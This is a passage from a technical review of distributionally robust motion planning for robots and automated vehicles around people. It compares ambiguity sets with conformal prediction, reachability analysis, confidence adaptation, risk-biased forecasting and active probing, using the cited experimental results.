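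The KL set is less well justified than the word "bound" suggests. The controller uses observed behaviour to decide whether to enlarge a region, but the amount depends only on distance and two constants that Prashar chose. At 8 m, a driver who swerves violently gets the same enlargement as one who only just crosses the threshold. If the assumed factor were correct, the controller could simply multiply the region's size by it. The KL step adds some protection against other changes of similar size, but no data show that real reactions stay within that size.

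Prashar also notes that as an uncooperative driver comes closer, the region grows, and the planner may find no acceptable plan when one is most needed.

### Stubborn and adversarial people

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, tested what happens when a robot predicts that it will influence people but they respond differently. Their method, SLIDE, is related to distributionally robust planning, but it guards against every likely human action instead of using an ambiguity set of distributions. They ran the test in a simulation where a human arm and a robotic arm reached for mugs and bottles on a table.

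A neural network predicts what the person will do over the next second, given the robot's plan for the next two seconds. SLIDE discards very unlikely behaviours and calculates the range of forces involved in the rest. During training, a simulated adversary may choose any action within that range, and the robot learns to reach an object without a collision. On average, the range was about 40% of what the person could physically do when the network was given the robot's plan, compared with 62% when it was not.

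Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each method. The simulated person preferred a different type of object from the robot's and would switch targets to get one.

| Method | Collisions | Task completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Guards against every possible action | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Likely actions, ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
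| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was faster because it could choose an object and rely on the person to move to another. The collision rates of 1.4% and 1.9% differ by only five collisions in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

Pandya and colleagues then changed the simulated person without retraining the robot. The collision rate was 1.8% with a stubborn person, who never switched targets. It rose to 3.8% with an adversarial person, who always went for the robot's apparent target, and the increase is probably not due to chance. They suggest that the range of likely actions still covered the stubborn person because the network gave some probability to keeping the same target. The adversarial person sometimes did the opposite of what the training data contained, which was outside that range. An ambiguity set that moves with the robot's plan has the same weakness if the model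 of how the robot influences people is wrong and the radius is too small to compensate.

The experiment did not test the other methods against the adversarial person. Someone who keeps reaching for the robot's target would probably cause more collisions with any controller, so the results don't show how much of the increase comes from the narrower range. The paper proposes that when predictions become poor, the robot should switch to the controller that guards against every possible action.

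### Replayed, simulated and live people

Many of the pedestrian tests in earlier sections, including those of Ryu and Mehr, Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, replayed recorded tracks. Replays contain real human motion, including hesitations and sudden turns, and let every planner be tested on the same crowd. They fairly test whether a planner copes with errors in forecasting people who do not react to the robot.

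In a replay, the true distribution of people's movements does not depend on the robot's plan, so a forecast that ignores the plan loses no accuracy. A planner that correctly expects real crowds to make room may collide in a replay because the recorded people keep walking. Replays can therefore make a robot look more dangerous than it would be among real people. They can also hide dangers, such as a pedestrian who steps aside in the same direction as the robot.

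Simulated pedestrians can react only according to the formula or learned policy that controls them. Live trials avoid this limitation, but no published trial appears to have tested a controller with an ambiguity set around a learned forecast of human behaviour on human participants. Beklaryan and colleagues' hardware test, for example, used drones.

*Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) comes closest to testing this. A wheeled Jackal robot drove through a laboratory with randomly placed obstacles and three people walking at random. It made 50 runs with each of three body shapes and had no collisions, so the true collision rate is below about 2% with 95% confidence. It reached its goal within 60 seconds in every run with its original body, but failed to do so in 16% and 10% of runs with the two larger ones. The live trial did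 not test another controller for comparison. The Wasserstein set covered errors in the laser measurements and in the robot's estimate of its own position, and the controller did not use a learned forecast of where people would go.

Researchers have also tested controllers without ambiguity sets around live pedestrians. In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025), people walked naturally from one side of a room to the other while interacting with the robot, which had no collisions in 65 seconds. The robot's controller, DRA-MPPI, was one of the baselines in Beklaryan and colleagues' simulations. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes trials in which 12 cameras tracked the people. The robot had fewer collisions when it predicted their motion one second ahead than when it used only their current positions.

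RSSAC, the crowd controller that Nishimura and colleagues tested among five people, is mathematically the closest to distributionally robust control because it combines a learned forecast with entropic risk. However, it doesn't set a radius, which would limit how far the true distribution of human behaviour could be from the forecast. In that small experiment, the robot did well only when its forecasts accounted for its own plans.

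## How much does the added caution cost?

A small ambiguity set costs little when the robot can adjust its plan smoothly. Let u measure how cautiously a robot drives, from 0 to 1, and suppose that its average cost is u² and its spread is 1 − u. The spread here is the rise in expected cost for each unit of forecast error. The worst expected cost over a set of radius ρ is then

u² + ρ(1 − u).

The ordinary planner chooses u = 0, and the robust planner chooses u = ρ/2. The robust planner's average cost is ρ²/4 higher, and its spread is ρ/2 lower.

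| ρ | Caution, u | Added average cost | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small step away from u = 0 barely raises the average cost, because that cost is at its minimum there and its curve is flat, while the spread falls at a steady rate.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a general version of this result for smooth problems with a single best decision. They penalise the imaginary opponent for relative entropy instead of limiting it, so their parameter is the θ of entropic risk. For small θ, the variance of the results on new data falls in proportion to θ, while the average result worsens only in proportion to θ². In a KL ball, θ grows in proportion to √ρ, so the variance falls in proportion to √ρ and the average worsens in proportion to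 ρ.

In one test, they chose a portfolio of ten assets using 50 months of returns. Setting θ to 3 reduced the estimated variance by 42% and the expected utility by 0.07%. In another test, on medical diagnosis, a little robustness improved the average result by 1.1%, but they show that such a gain is not guaranteed.

Two common ways of choosing θ did badly on the portfolio. Picking the value with the best average result gave θ = 0, which removes the robustness. Requiring the set to contain the true distribution with 90% to 99% confidence gave values from 55 to 63, far above the 2 to 5 that Gotoh and colleagues considered reasonable.

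They suggest drawing many new datasets from the recorded one, solving the problem on each at several values of θ, and testing the solutions on the original data. The designer then picks a value beyond which reducing the variance further would raise the average cost too much. A robot's designer could do this with recorded encounters, but would also have to count collisions, because a plan whose cost varies little can still collide too often. Resampling can't produce behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

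### Where caution becomes expensive

The theorem covers only small θ, and in the experiments the benefits diminished as θ grew. The table above shows the same pattern, since raising ρ from 1 to 2 adds 0.75 to the average cost but reduces the spread by only another 0.5.

The quadratic rule also fails when the robot has only a few options. At the junction, the car can only cross or wait, so caution doesn't reduce its performance until ρ passes 0.03, when the full loss occurs at once.

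Hard safety limits can increase the cost of extra caution. Suppose the robot already has to detour by a distance c around someone standing on its preferred line, at a cost of c². An extra margin m raises that cost by 2cm + m². With c = 1 m and m = 0.1 m, the increase is 0.21, compared with 0.01 for a robot that starts on its preferred line. Ryu and Mehr's crowd controller, whose positional cost rose as they lowered δ, works under such a limit.

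A limit can also rule out a route. A robot 0.6 m wide passing between two people who stand 3 m apart can leave at most 1.2 m on each side. If the ordinary planner requires 0.8 m, there are 40 cm to spare. With δ = 0.05, each centimetre of the 1-Wasserstein radius ρ adds 20 cm to the required clearance, so the robot cannot pass between them if ρ exceeds 2 cm. It then has to take another route, however long, or stop.

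### The freezing robot problem

In a dense crowd, a robot's planner can classify every path forward as unsafe. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. It occurs when the environment exceeds a certain level of complexity. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that growing uncertainty in the forecast makes it harder for a robot to find a path through a crowd, but is not the main reason it fails. Even a robot that knows everyone's future path exactly can run out of free space if it treats those paths as fixed, because each additional person leaves less room. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder can be enough to force a detour, even if they would gladly let the robot through.

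The same argument applies to ambiguity sets. Setting ρ to zero does not prevent freezing if the forecast leaves out people's willingness to make room. A positive ρ can only make freezing more likely, because the worst-case cost over a set that contains the forecast is at least as high as the cost under the forecast.

Trautman tested the idea in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor at no more than 0.3 m/s, among people who had passed warning signs but had no instructions. One planner modelled how people and the robot make room for each other, and another predicted each person's movement separately. Trautman stopped the robot and counted the run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of a person or wall and a collision seemed imminent.

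| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperation, same individual forecasts | 108 | 19% |
| Cooperation, simpler individual forecasts | 89 | 28% |

The planner without cooperation often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. The difference is too large to be chance, but the person who judged the runs had also developed the cooperative planners. Above 0.8 people per square metre, almost every run with either of the first two planners was unsafe. None of the planners used an ambiguity set.

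Researchers still describe freezing as a problem. *TASC* (2026), on service robots in crowds, gives the same explanation as Trautman. According to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), planners trained by reinforcement learning often freeze too. One remedy it describes is to predict where the robot is likely to get stuck and keep it out of those areas. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), which studies guide robots for blind people, calls freezing an ongoing challenge and explores giving the user more control. Such remedies are hard to evaluate because, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out, many demonstrations in dense crowds don't test the robot at densities it has not met before.

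### When caution is dangerous

Too much caution can also cause collisions, as it did in Sung and colleagues' simulated left turn. The clearest evidence of this on real roads concerns sudden braking.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) closes a US safety investigation into a fleet of 258 automated vehicles whose unexpected braking had led to rear-end collisions, two of which injured motorcyclists. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Zoox, the manufacturer, described two faults. The software may have "reacted overcautiously" and braked too hard if a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crossing when the light turned green. It could also brake hard when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached quickly from behind. The second fault fits the injuries better, so the case is stronger evidence that unnecessary braking is dangerous than that excessive caution towards people ahead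 caused these crashes.

An automated car that brakes hard can be hit from behind. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, with another vehicle 12 m behind it at the same speed. When the car brakes, the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², stopping in 23.3 m. If the automated car brakes at 3 m/s², it travels another 16.7 m, and the vehicle behind stops about 5 m short of it. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it travels only 6.3 m, and the other vehicle hits it.

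If a planner's loss covers only the people ahead, widening the ambiguity set for a pedestrian can make the vehicle brake hard more often without accounting for the risk to the driver behind. A designer can correct this by including following vehicles in the loss, with an ambiguity set for their reactions too.

Reducing caution everywhere would be unsafe. Shepardson (2025) reports that Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas because the software could mispredict the movement of a car that approached slowly from the side and stopped. In Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the regulator describes stationary automated vehicles blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters. It attributes these incidents to a failure to detect and respond to emergency scenes, so they are poor evidence about the downsides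 of caution.

### How approximations add up

A controller can be more cautious than its ambiguity set requires, because it replaces a difficult calculation with several easier ones that all err on the safe side.

Replacing a collision probability with CVaR usually accounts for a small part of the added caution. If a person's position has a Gaussian standard deviation of 0.2 m, keeping the probability of crossing a straight edge below 5% requires 0.33 m of clearance, and the corresponding CVaR limit requires 0.41 m. Under a moment-based ambiguity set, the two limits are the same for a single constraint, so the replacement adds no clearance. Using a bound instead of the exact worst case can add more caution. For example, the fixed margin ρ/δ stays the same even when a railing separates the robot from a pedestrian.

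The added caution has a much larger effect when the designer wants to limit the risk of a whole plan. A four-second plan with steps of 0.1 seconds has 40 steps. The probability of at least one collision is never more than the sum of the probabilities at each step, so a limit of 0.125% per step keeps the overall probability at or below 5%. The table gives the radius of the circle around a person's predicted position that the robot must avoid, assuming a standard deviation of 0.2 m along each axis.

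| Limit of 5% on | Limit per step | Any distribution with this mean and covariance | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step | 5% | 1.26 m | 0.49 m |
| 40 steps (4 seconds) | 0.125% | 8.0 m | 0.73 m |
| 6,000 steps (10 minutes) | 0.0008% | 98 m | 0.97 m |

Splitting the limit over 40 steps multiplies the moment-based radius by 6.3 but the Gaussian radius by only 1.5. With the same split, a 1-Wasserstein radius of 1 cm would add 8 m of clearance instead of 20 cm.

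The sum would be nearly exact if collisions at different steps were independent, but they are usually part of the same event. Someone who stands in the robot's way for one second is there for ten steps, so the sum counts that person ten times. The moment-based radius of 8.0 m would be necessary only if the person were 8.0 m from the predicted position at one step and back at it 0.1 seconds later, which would require moving at 80 m/s. The planner does not rule out this movement, because it has a separate ambiguity set for each step and takes the worst case in each set separately.

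Letting the opponent choose again at each step also compounds errors over a sequence of decisions. Suppose the forecast gives a driver a 5% chance of failing to yield in each of three successive seconds, independently. The chance that the driver fails to yield in all three is 0.0125%. If the opponent can raise each probability to 10%, that chance rises to 0.1%, eight times as high.

Many controllers apply δ to each step separately, which avoids the extra caution that splitting it across the steps would require. Ryu and Mehr's controller does this, and so does the planner in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, although its confidence level covers the whole trajectory. Over forty steps, limits of 5% add up to 200%, which is no useful limit on the risk of the whole plan, even if the robot keeps too far from people at every step.

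Replanning widens the gap. Even if each four-second plan had its own 5% limit on the probability of collision, a ten-minute trip would contain 150 such periods. A robot that reached the limit in every period, with independent risks, would almost certainly collide. Actual collision rates are much lower because most plans stay well inside the limit, but this depends on the surroundings and is not guaranteed.

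Planners also divide the allowed risk among people. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* notes that Summers's planner gives every obstacle an equal share, however far away it is. If two people share a 5% limit in the example above, equal shares of 2.5% require 1.79 m of clearance from each. But if one person is 10 m away, their worst-case probability is only 0.08%, so the nearer person could have the remaining 4.92%, which requires only 1.28 m.

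### Ways to reduce the waste

Treating different kinds of motion separately makes the set smaller, as it did for the pedestrian who may pass a lamp post on either side. With the limit split over 40 steps, that pedestrian requires one circle of 29.4 m under a single mean and covariance, or two of 8.0 m under separate sets. Even with separate sets, the circles are larger than they would be if the limit were not split.

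Ning and colleagues, who build separate sets of this kind, also limit the computing time. Their algorithm merges groups of movements that are close to one another, and they prove that merging preserves the safety guarantee. More merging makes planning faster but more cautious. For each obstacle and future step, their controller finds a straight line that the obstacle will stay behind, with the worst-case CVaR within its limit, and keeps the robot on the other side. This makes the robot's problem much easier to solve but prevents it from using any free space on the obstacle's side. They report an advantage over existing methods in simulations with randomly moving obstacles, not people.

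With an exact worst-case probability, a planner doesn't need to divide risk among obstacles. The planner in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* treats all obstacles as a single forbidden region, which can have any shape. It grows a tree of candidate paths, so it only has to check each new point rather than solve an optimisation problem to find the worst distribution.

Calculating the worst-case collision probability for all obstacles together can be less cautious than calculating it for each obstacle separately. Suppose there are 100 samples of the robot's position and ρ = 1 cm, so the opponent can move samples by 100 cm in total. Ten samples are 20 cm from one obstacle, ten are 20 cm from another, and the rest are far from both. The opponent can push five samples into a collision, so the exact worst-case probability is 5%. A planner that treats the obstacles separately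 lets the opponent use the full 100 cm for each one and gets 10%.

In the paper's simulations, the method found valid paths through clutter under strict limits and outperformed two planners that used moment-based sets. The uncertainty came from disturbances to the robot's own motion, so these tests do not show how the method would perform with learned forecasts of people.

Another remedy is to assume the worst only where it could lead to a collision. Lo, Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces* with a planner that guards against the worst human action rather than against a set of distributions. In simulation, a robot crossed paths with three pedestrians, who could be cautious, aggressive or cooperative. These behaviours were based on observations of people responding to a robot in a public atrium. Each planner made 20 runs.

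| Planner | Average delay | Runs in which the first plan did not foresee a slow-down |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case throughout | 4.95 s | 0% |
| Worst case only in the last second before a possible collision | 3.22 s | 15% |
| Ordinary forecast, with an emergency slow-down | 3.35 s | 70% |

All three planners slowed the robot down in every run, and none had a collision, though Lo and colleagues did not count close contact at 0.3 m/s or less as a collision. Planning for the worst case only in the last second reduced the delay by 35%, much more than chance would explain. The planner with an emergency slow-down had almost as short a delay, so the main benefit of planning for the worst case in the last second was fewer surprises.

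A robot can also keep less clearance if its plan allows for what it will learn later. Suppose a pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m one second ahead and 0.4 m four seconds ahead. At δ = 0.05 under a moment-based set, a plan that commits to a path at the start needs 2.53 m of clearance at the four-second point. If the robot will measure the person's position again after three seconds and can then choose between passing and stopping, the passing branch needs only the one-second clearance of 0.63 m. In Rhinehart and colleagues' simulated left turns, only the planner with this kind of flexibility was usually both fast and safe.

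The saving depends on the robot having a safe alternative when the new measurement arrives. Some earlier planners kept the predicted spread at the level of the measurement noise, on the grounds that the robot would replan. Trautman objects that this does not prevent freezing in dense crowds. The robot could also hit a person if the next measurement shows them in its way and there is no longer room to stop.

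## When do other defences work better?

Much of the performance lost by using an ambiguity set comes from guarding against behaviour that people cannot or do not show. Other defences use direct measurements of the forecast's past errors, or do without the forecast, and some reduce performance less. Few experiments compare them with an ambiguity set on equal terms, so the choice depends largely on the assumptions behind each defence.

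### Regions built from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to draw a region that contains a person's next position at a chosen rate. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a model predictive controller around it. The designer sets aside K recordings that played no part in training and measures how far each prediction was from the person's actual position. The radius of the region is the p-th smallest of these errors, where

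p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With 19 errors and δ = 0.1, p is 18. If nothing distinguishes the next pedestrian encounter from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest. If the 18th smallest of the original errors is 0.62 m, the new error has a 90% chance of being no larger than that. The argument holds for any distribution of errors, and a less accurate forecaster gets a larger region.

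Exchangeability, the condition that every ordering of the errors is equally likely, fails when the robot moves to a place where people are less predictable. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m along each axis, the 90% region has a radius of 0.43 m. In a new place where the standard deviation is 0.3 m, the same region contains only 64% of positions, and collecting more data from the old place does not help. Exchangeability also fails if the robot changes how people walk, which Lindemann and colleagues assume does not happen.

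Even when the condition holds, the rate is an average over encounters. If 5% of pedestrians are running children, a region that contains 93% of the adults and 33% of the children still meets a 90% target.

When the recordings do represent the people the robot will meet, conformal prediction can be far less cautious than an ambiguity set. For example, if the forecast is a single predicted position with the same Gaussian errors of 0.2 m, the average error is 25 cm, so a 1-Wasserstein ball needs a radius ρ of 25 cm to include the true distribution. At δ = 0.05 this adds 5 m of clearance, whereas the conformal region needs about 0.49 m with enough recordings. The Wasserstein clearance is larger because it is based only on the average error and has to allow for the worst possible distribution of large errors, while conformal prediction measures those errors. The gap narrows if the forecast already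 describes the spread well, because a smaller ball then includes the true distribution.

Conformal prediction also works better when the limit applies to the risk over a whole trip. Lindemann and colleagues divide the allowed risk δ equally among the time steps. For a 5% limit over 40 steps, the same division made the moment-based circle in the previous section grow to 8.0 m, whereas a conformal region would need about 0.73 m if the errors were Gaussian. The guarantee for the trip uses only the regions one step ahead, because the robot replans at every step. It also requires the planner to find an acceptable plan each time.

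This defence needs a lot of data. Forty steps need at least 799 recordings. With fewer, the formula requires an error larger than any in the list, so the region becomes infinite. A ten-minute trip with 6,000 steps needs about 120,000 recordings of whole trips, and Cheng and colleagues' limit of 10⁻⁸ needs about 100 million recordings for a single step.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method only on simulated pedestrians. With three pedestrians, 2,000 calibration recordings and δ = 0.05, the regions contained the whole track in 498 of 500 tests. This rate of 99.6% exceeds the guaranteed 95%, so dividing δ among the steps still made the regions larger than necessary. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossing a junction with four pedestrians violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs. This second result is weaker support for the theorem than it looks, because the proof doesn't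 cover two changes they made to get a workable controller: they used the smallest region found at any time of the trip, and they allowed the planner to violate the constraint at a penalty.

### Keeping the regions valid

Several methods try to relax the exchangeability assumption. Lindemann and colleagues suggest enlarging the regions so that they hold for every distribution within a set distance of the recorded one. Prashar later tested this approach in simulated traffic, using a KL ball to define the set of distributions. *CoCoNav* corrects its regions using both the latest error and the accumulated errors. Its limit on misses holds only over the long run, so a 10% miss rate over ten minutes could come from a single minute in which every region fails.

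*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would respond to the robot's plan, recalculates the prediction regions from those simulations and then revises the plan. The guarantee applies to real people only to the extent that they behave like the simulated ones.

Conformal prediction can also supply the radius of an ambiguity set. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use it to calibrate a KL set for a robot arm that predicts the results of its own actions from camera images. They also exclude outcomes unlike anything in the training data, because including impossible outcomes would make the robot too cautious. On a physical arm, the method cut the failure rate of a safety filter from 44% to 13%. The uncertainty came from objects, not people. Beklaryan and colleagues note that obstacles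 with the same forecaster and similar errors can share one sequence of radii, so a designer could pool the held-out errors of many pedestrians in a crowd. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats the two approaches together.

### Asking people what they want

A region around a predicted position is a poor summary when a person might go left or right. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) calibrates a set of intents instead. A neural network gives each possible intent a confidence score, and the robot keeps those that reach a threshold. If the same action suits all the remaining intents, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks the person.

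Calibration sets the threshold together with the network's "temperature", which controls how evenly the network spreads its confidence. A task counts as an error if the set omits the best action at any step. Lidard and colleagues try a grid of combinations on 400 recorded interactions and keep only those for which a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the error rate is too high. In the navigation tests, this gives 99% confidence that errors occur in at most 15% of tasks.

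In one simulation, a robot car and a human-driven car had to swap ends of a room using any of five hallways, each wide enough for only one car. The simulated driver picked a hallway without announcing it.

| Method | Success | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold and temperature | 86% | 27% |
| Calibrated threshold only (KnowNo) | 87% | 58% |
| Uncalibrated confidence scores | 86% | 54% |
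| Never asks | 59% | 0% |

Calibrating the temperature as well as the threshold halved the number of requests for help at almost the same success rate. With a better intent predictor, requests fell to 4%. The benefit was smaller when physical robot arms sorted household objects with a person. The robot asked for help in 87% of tasks, compared with 98% for KnowNo. Another simulation, set in a household, is hard to interpret because it shows 86% success with no requests, although the version that never asks succeeded in only 61% of tasks.

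An ambiguity-set planner in the hallway would need one plan that is acceptable for every likely choice, and such a plan may not exist. Asking the person removes the ambiguity, but it requires a complete list of intents and a person who can answer, which rules out most encounters with strangers in traffic. The guarantee is also loose for collision avoidance, because even with no mistakes in 400 interactions, the test could not certify an error rate below about 1.1%. A designer could combine the methods by having the robot ask only when the worst-case risk over an ambiguity set exceeds a chosen limit.

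### Guarding against every possible movement

Reachability analysis is the strongest defence against behaviour that the forecaster leaves out. It calculates every position a person could physically reach and keeps the robot out of all of them. It needs limits on human speed and acceleration but no forecast, so forecast errors cannot make it unsafe.

Guarding against everything a pedestrian can do can be less cautious than guarding against an ambiguity set. A standing pedestrian who can move at up to 2 m/s could be 0.2 m away after 0.1 seconds and 8 m away after four seconds. The moment-based set with a 5% limit over 40 steps required 8.0 m at every step, which is more cautious at every step except the last, where the two are equal. The set is larger because it includes people who move faster than anyone can run.

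Over longer times, or near many people, reachability leaves the robot nowhere to go. A weaker requirement is that the robot can always stop in time. A delivery robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in half a second, while a pedestrian covers at most 1 m. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 1.25 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to step 2.5 m into the road, so under this rule it could not pass a busy pavement at that speed. The rule also depends on a stationary robot being safe, which is doubtful for a car with traffic behind it.

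Guarding against every possible action also slowed the robot in Pandya and colleagues' reaching task. Reachability therefore works best in the last second before a possible collision, when Lo and colleagues' planner assumed the worst, with a forecast used for anything further ahead. It is also easy to combine with an ambiguity set, because the designer can remove every distribution that assigns probability to positions people could not reach.

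### Lowering confidence when a person is surprising

A robot can detect when a person does not fit its model, instead of preparing for every error in advance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) start from the noisily rational model, in which θ sets how reliably people choose the best action. They treat θ as a measure of the model's accuracy, not of the person's rationality. The forecast is a narrow band towards the expected goal when θ is high, and spreads out in all directions when θ is low.

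The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of θ and updates them after every observed movement. Suppose there are only two values. A sidestep has a probability of 1% under the high value and 20% under the low one, and the robot starts 90% sure of the high value. After one sidestep, the probability of the high value is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.020) = 31%. After a second sidestep, it is 2%. Between observations, the robot moves the probabilities slightly closer together, so that old evidence gradually loses weight.

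Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In one layout, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about. The robot that adapted θ generally kept further from them than robots that kept θ fixed at a high or low value, and it reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, adapting θ made little difference.

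The safety certificate in the paper is weaker than its name suggests. Reachability analysis limits how far the quadcopter can stray from its own plan, but the method only approximates the collision probability for a whole path, using the highest probability at any single moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this can underestimate the risk and rely on replanning to correct it.

A flatter forecast works well for someone who persistently departs from the model for an unknown reason. It adjusts only after the first surprising movement, as SIED-MPC's radius does. Like the noisily rational model, it cannot represent people who reliably choose the worse option, whereas an ambiguity set can include them from the start. A flattened forecast and an ambiguity set would work well together, since the forecast gives some probability to every movement in the model and a KL ball can then raise it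 further.

### Training the forecaster to be pessimistic

A planner that samples from a forecast can miss rare dangers. *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) leaves the planner unchanged and biases the forecaster towards dangerous outcomes, so that they appear in its samples more often. At the junction, where the forecast gives a 5% probability that the other driver will not yield, crossing has a CVaR of 10 at δ = 0.5. A risk-biased forecast would raise that probability to 10%, which makes the ordinary expected cost 10 as well.

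RAP starts with a trained network that turns random numbers into possible trajectories. It adds a second network that shifts the distribution of those random numbers based on the person's past movements, the robot's plan and the chosen level of risk. Training pushes the average cost of the shifted forecast towards the CVaR of the original one, while a penalty on relative entropy keeps the two forecasts close. Training also penalises underestimates of risk more heavily than overestimates.

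CVaR is a worst case over a set of distributions, so RAP's experiments are in effect a comparison with one kind of distributionally robust planning. A simulated car approached a crossing pedestrian who walked 25% slower in the test than in the training data. The table gives the average cost over 500 runs. The cost rises as the time to a collision falls.

| Planner, with δ = 0.05 where it applies | 64 samples | 1 sample |
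|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner and forecast | 0.44 | – |
| CVaR planner, ordinary forecast | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary planner, RAP forecast | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With 64 samples, the difference between CVaR and RAP is small. With one sample, CVaR equals the cost of that sample, so it gives the planner no information about risk, and the planner does about as badly as the ordinary one. RAP's main advantage is therefore faster planning, because it does the heavy sampling during training. Neither method removed the effect of the change in walking speed, since both still had higher costs than the ordinary planner's 0.23 at the original speed.

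RAP cannot predict behaviour that the original forecaster never learned to generate. Nishimura and colleagues also warn that RAP may underestimate risk at the most cautious settings, which makes it unsuitable for guarding against very rare catastrophes. On Waymo's recordings of real traffic, they could not give the network the robot's future plan, and in one example the forecast guarded against a path that the car did not take. The learned pessimism may also fail in unfamiliar places, where an ambiguity set with a fixed radius would keep its full margin. A designer could train a similar network to reproduce the worst case over a KL or Wasserstein ball, much as Hakobyan and Yang did with their risk bound.

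### Acting to find out

Human drivers often inch forward to see whether someone will let them in, and such probing can greatly reduce the worst-case cost. At the junction with ρ = 0.05, the worst-case probability of not yielding is 10%, so crossing costs 10 and waiting costs 8. Suppose the car can safely edge forward at a cost of 1 and the other driver's response reveals whether they will yield. The car then waits only if the driver does not yield, and the worst-case cost falls to 1 + 0.10 × 8 = 1.8. If half of the drivers who will not yield first appear to slow down, the cost rises to 6.4, and if more than about two thirds of them do, waiting without probing is better.

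*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) obtains this behaviour without an explicit reward for information. For each group of similar candidate plans, a neural network called SMART generates several possible responses from the surrounding vehicles. A plan that provokes a clear response leaves fewer plausible futures, which lowers its estimated collision risk. The paper compares this planner with four others that use the same forecaster and search method, so the planners differ only in how they use the forecast. The other drivers were all simulated and varied in their willingness to cooperate.

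| How the planner uses the forecast | Collisions, on-ramp | Completed lane merges | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0% | 75% | 5% |
| Forecast made before planning | 10% | 37.5% | 15% |
| Forecast based on the previous plan | 25% | 56.25% | 10% |
| One likeliest response to each plan | 20% | 62.5% | 20% |
| Several responses with fixed probabilities | 15% | 56.25% | 30% |

On the ramp, the planners that expected other drivers to react but did not probe collided more often than the planner that ignored reactions. They tended to assume that an approaching driver would yield, the same error that made Rhinehart and colleagues' "overconfident" planner unsafe. However, the paper reports only 20 runs per scenario, so collision rates of 0% and 10% mean zero and two collisions, a difference that could easily be chance. The merge rates are also multiples of one sixteenth, which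 does not fit 20 runs.

Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*. Their car estimates the probability that another driver's intent is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. It chooses movements that should make it more certain of that intent and steer the driver towards yielding, while a CVaR limit rules out probes that are too risky. In 500 simulated runs per planner, it completed 96% of lane merges safely, compared with 87% for a chance-constrained planner, and took 2.0 seconds instead of 4.7. At a junction without signals, the success rates were 94% and 84%.

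These differences are much too large to be due to chance. The chance-constrained baseline is also the closest either study comes to testing an ambiguity set, since the published version of that planner corrects its estimated moments for sampling error. But probing works best when drivers react predictably, as the simulated drivers always did. A real driver may not notice the car edging forward, or may speed up to close the gap. Chakravarty and colleagues report that in dense, fast traffic the car had little opportunity to probe, misjudged aggressive drivers and sometimes crashed.

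Probing reduces uncertainty about which of several known behaviours a person will choose, whereas an ambiguity set only guards against that uncertainty. The set gives better protection when the model of how people respond is wrong. A planner could use both by allowing a probe only if its worst-case risk over the set is acceptable, including the case in which the other driver ignores the probe.

### Matching the method to the situation

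| Situation | Suitable method | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Many recordings from similar places, and people who hardly react to the robot | Conformal prediction | New encounters resemble the recorded ones |
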